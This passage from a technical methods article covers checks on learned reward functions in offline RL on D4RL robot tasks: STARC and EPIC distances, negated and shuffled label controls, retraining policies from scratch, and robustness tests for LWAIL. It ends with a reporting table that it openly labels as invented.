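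STARC gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst loss of true return from relying on the learned reward. The bounds apply to all pairs of policies, including suboptimal ones, which suits offline RL because the data may not support an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of loss. However, their proofs assume finite numbers of states and actions, so STARC can be measured on D4RL's continuous robot tasks, but the bounds aren't guaranteed there.

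Unlike EPIC, STARC depends on the environment's dynamics, so a small STARC distance gives no guarantee for a robot with a different body. EPIC's bound holds even in an unseen environment if the coverage is good enough.

### Negated and shuffled labels

A learned reward can be close to the true one and still have had no effect on the policy. Negating the learned labels and retraining tests this, and requires one more offline run per seed. If the score doesn't fall, as happened when ATAC was trained with the negated true reward on Hopper's medium data, the policy didn't depend on what the labels measure.

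If the Hopper and Walker2d data mark a fall as the end of an episode, the effect of negating the labels is hard to interpret. Mostly negative labels favour falling, because it stops further negative rewards, so the score may drop even if the labels are otherwise meaningless. Replacing each label $r$ with $2m-r$, where $m$ is the average label, avoids this problem because it reverses the order of the labels but keeps their average the same. For example, if the labels average 0.6, a label of 0.9 becomes 0.3.

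Shuffling assigns the same labels to randomly chosen transitions. The expected label is then $m$ everywhere, so this run is a control with a constant reward of $m$ plus a realistic amount of noise. Researchers should rescale the labels before shuffling them, because shuffling makes episode totals more alike, and dividing by their range afterward would magnify the noise.

Another version shuffles labels only within each episode, which preserves each episode's total reward. If the score holds up under this shuffle but falls after a full shuffle, the labels helped the learner choose between episodes but not between actions within them. This result is likely on medium-expert data if the labels only separate the expert half from the medium half.

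A large drop in performance when the reward labels are negated or shuffled shows that the policy depended on the labels, but not that the labels are correct. Reversing labels that measure resemblance to a demonstrator would also lower performance. Tanaka and colleagues do not report a run with negated or shuffled labels. Neither does *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), whose method trains policies online.

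### Retraining from scratch

The check that takes the most computation is to freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it in the simulator. The new policy has no recorded behaviour to copy, and its exploration can uncover bad behaviour that the reward scores highly.

A policy trained alongside a reward can succeed even when the finished reward is useless for training a new one, which is why the reward is frozen and tested on a new policy. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policies that AIRL trained together with its rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the same finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

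McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied this failure on HalfCheetah in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), using rewards learned from simulated preferences. They varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of preferences. For each amount, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. With more training, the original policy's return rose, but the new policies' returns fell.

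They suspect the preference data were the cause. With the largest budget, 8 million steps, almost all the compared segments came from good running, so they gave the reward network little information about how to get from bad running to good, which an untrained policy needs. If this explanation is right, a reward learned from D4RL expert data could have the same weakness, and no test on the same expert data would reveal it.

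In a simpler two-room task, McKinney and colleagues traced the failures to places the original policy rarely visited, where the network sometimes predicted very high rewards. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The original policy's performance hardly changed, so measuring it alone would have missed the improvement.

The length of training matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes training new policies on corrected rewards for traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. The policies were near-optimal in all three, but the glucose policy got worse when training continued for many more steps than the reward learning had used. Retraining results should therefore show the whole learning curve for the true return, continuing well past the point where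 it first levels off.

### Learned and true rewards under online training

Yang and colleagues compared their learned reward with the true one under online training. Their method, LWAIL, trains a network to distinguish the policy's state changes from those in a single expert trajectory, and uses the network's output, mapped to a value between 0 and 1, as the reward. LWAIL compares states in a representation learned from 10,000 random transitions, which is meant to reflect how easily the robot can get from one state to another. TD3, a standard online RL algorithm, trains the policy for a million steps.

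In a direct comparison with three seeds, the learned reward did at least as well as the true reward. The scores below come from separate experiments and include a run on the true reward, compressed into the same range with the same function.

| Robot | True reward | Squeezed true reward | LWAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 105.5 | 84.2 | 108.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 76.1 | 30.8 | 90.4 |
| Ant | 89.2 | 34.8 | 90.5 |

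Dataset bias can't explain these results, because TD3 collects its own data instead of learning from a fixed dataset. HalfCheetah gives the clearest evidence, because in Hopper an always-positive reward would already encourage the agent to stay upright. LWAIL's reward must therefore contain a good deal of information about running.

LWAIL updates the reward throughout training, as AIRL does, and Yang and colleagues don't describe freezing the final version and training a new policy on it, so this doesn't test a finished reward. The higher score on HalfCheetah also doesn't mean the learned reward is more correct than the true one. TD3 failed to find the best policy for the true reward in a million steps, while training on the learned reward brought it to about the expert trajectory's score of 88.4.

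The squeezed true reward shows that a correlation check can miss a flaw in a reward. Squeezing doesn't change which of two steps earns more, so the rank correlation with the true reward is perfect. But HalfCheetah's expert earns about 12 per step, and the squeezing function already reaches 0.993 at a reward of 5. The robot therefore gains almost nothing from running faster, and its score falls from 76.1 to 30.8.

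### Changed starting points and changed robots

Two rewards that lead to similar scores in the original task can lead to very different scores when the task changes slightly. Yang and colleagues added noise to the starting state in D4RL's mazes and compared LWAIL with a version that lacks the learned representation. In the medium maze without noise, LWAIL scored 144.6 and the simpler version scored 117.9. With a small amount of noise, LWAIL scored 143.4 and the simpler version scored −17.0, which is worse than acting at random.

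They also tested demonstrations from a HalfCheetah with a torso half the normal length. LWAIL scored 24.3, far below the score of about 90 with matching demonstrations but slightly above SMODICE's 23.2. They describe LWAIL as robust to the mismatch. A reward for running forward would apply to either body, so LWAIL's reward seems to describe how the expert's body moves more than the expert's goal.

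*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* gives a simpler example of a hidden mistake in a learned reward. In two small grid worlds, policies trained on the learned reward had almost the same returns as those trained on the true reward, even though the two rewards had very different values in one of the worlds. In a new world with an object that destroys the goal, an agent following the learned reward would go to that object and get a true return of zero.

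The true reward needs to be tested under the same changes. If a heavier robot also learns badly with the true reward, a low score with the learned reward is weak evidence against the learned reward. Hopper and Walker2d also need a test with a positive constant reward, to show how much of the score comes from staying upright.

When a simulator would take too many resources, researchers can transfer the learned reward to a dataset of different quality, as Zeng and colleagues did with Offline ML-IRL, or use it to rank trajectories, as Chen and colleagues did. Both tests take fewer resources, but the first still needs zero- and constant-reward controls, and the second is only as hard as the trajectories are to rank.

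### A worked reporting table

The table shows how these results could appear together for one method and two datasets. The method and all the numbers are invented. Policy scores are normalised, and all use the same settings and number of seeds.

| Invented result | Hopper medium | HalfCheetah medium-expert | Claim the row supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 53 | 61 | None about the reward |
| Offline, true reward | 86 | 92 | The learner works on both datasets |
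| Offline, best uninformative reward | 91 | 62 | Only the HalfCheetah data can test a reward |
| Offline, learned reward | 90 | 86 | The method produces good policies on both |
| Share of headroom | undefined | 80% | The HalfCheetah reward is informative |
| Offline, learned labels reversed around their average | 89 | 43 | Only the HalfCheetah policy depended on the order of the labels |
| Offline, learned labels shuffled | 91 | 61 | The HalfCheetah gain comes from which transitions get high labels |
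| EPIC distance, same file | 0.15 | 0.12 | Both rewards roughly match the true one on recorded behaviour |
| EPIC distance, random, replay and expert files | 0.52 | 0.24 | The match largely disappears on Hopper and weakens on HalfCheetah |
| Online from scratch: true / constant / learned | 98 / 31 / 33 | 90 / 0 / 68 | The HalfCheetah reward can train a new policy without the dataset |
| Online, heavier torso: true / learned | 85 / 30 | 80 / 29 | Neither learned reward transfers to a changed robot |

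Hopper would look like the better result if a paper reported only BC, the true reward and the learned reward, since the learned reward beats the true one there. The other rows show that the Hopper score is not evidence about the quality of the reward, and that a new policy trained on it learns little more than to stand still. The HalfCheetah results would support a claim that the method learned something about running that is useful beyond the recorded data, but not that it recovered the true reward, because the learned reward trains a slower runner and stops working when the robot's body changes.
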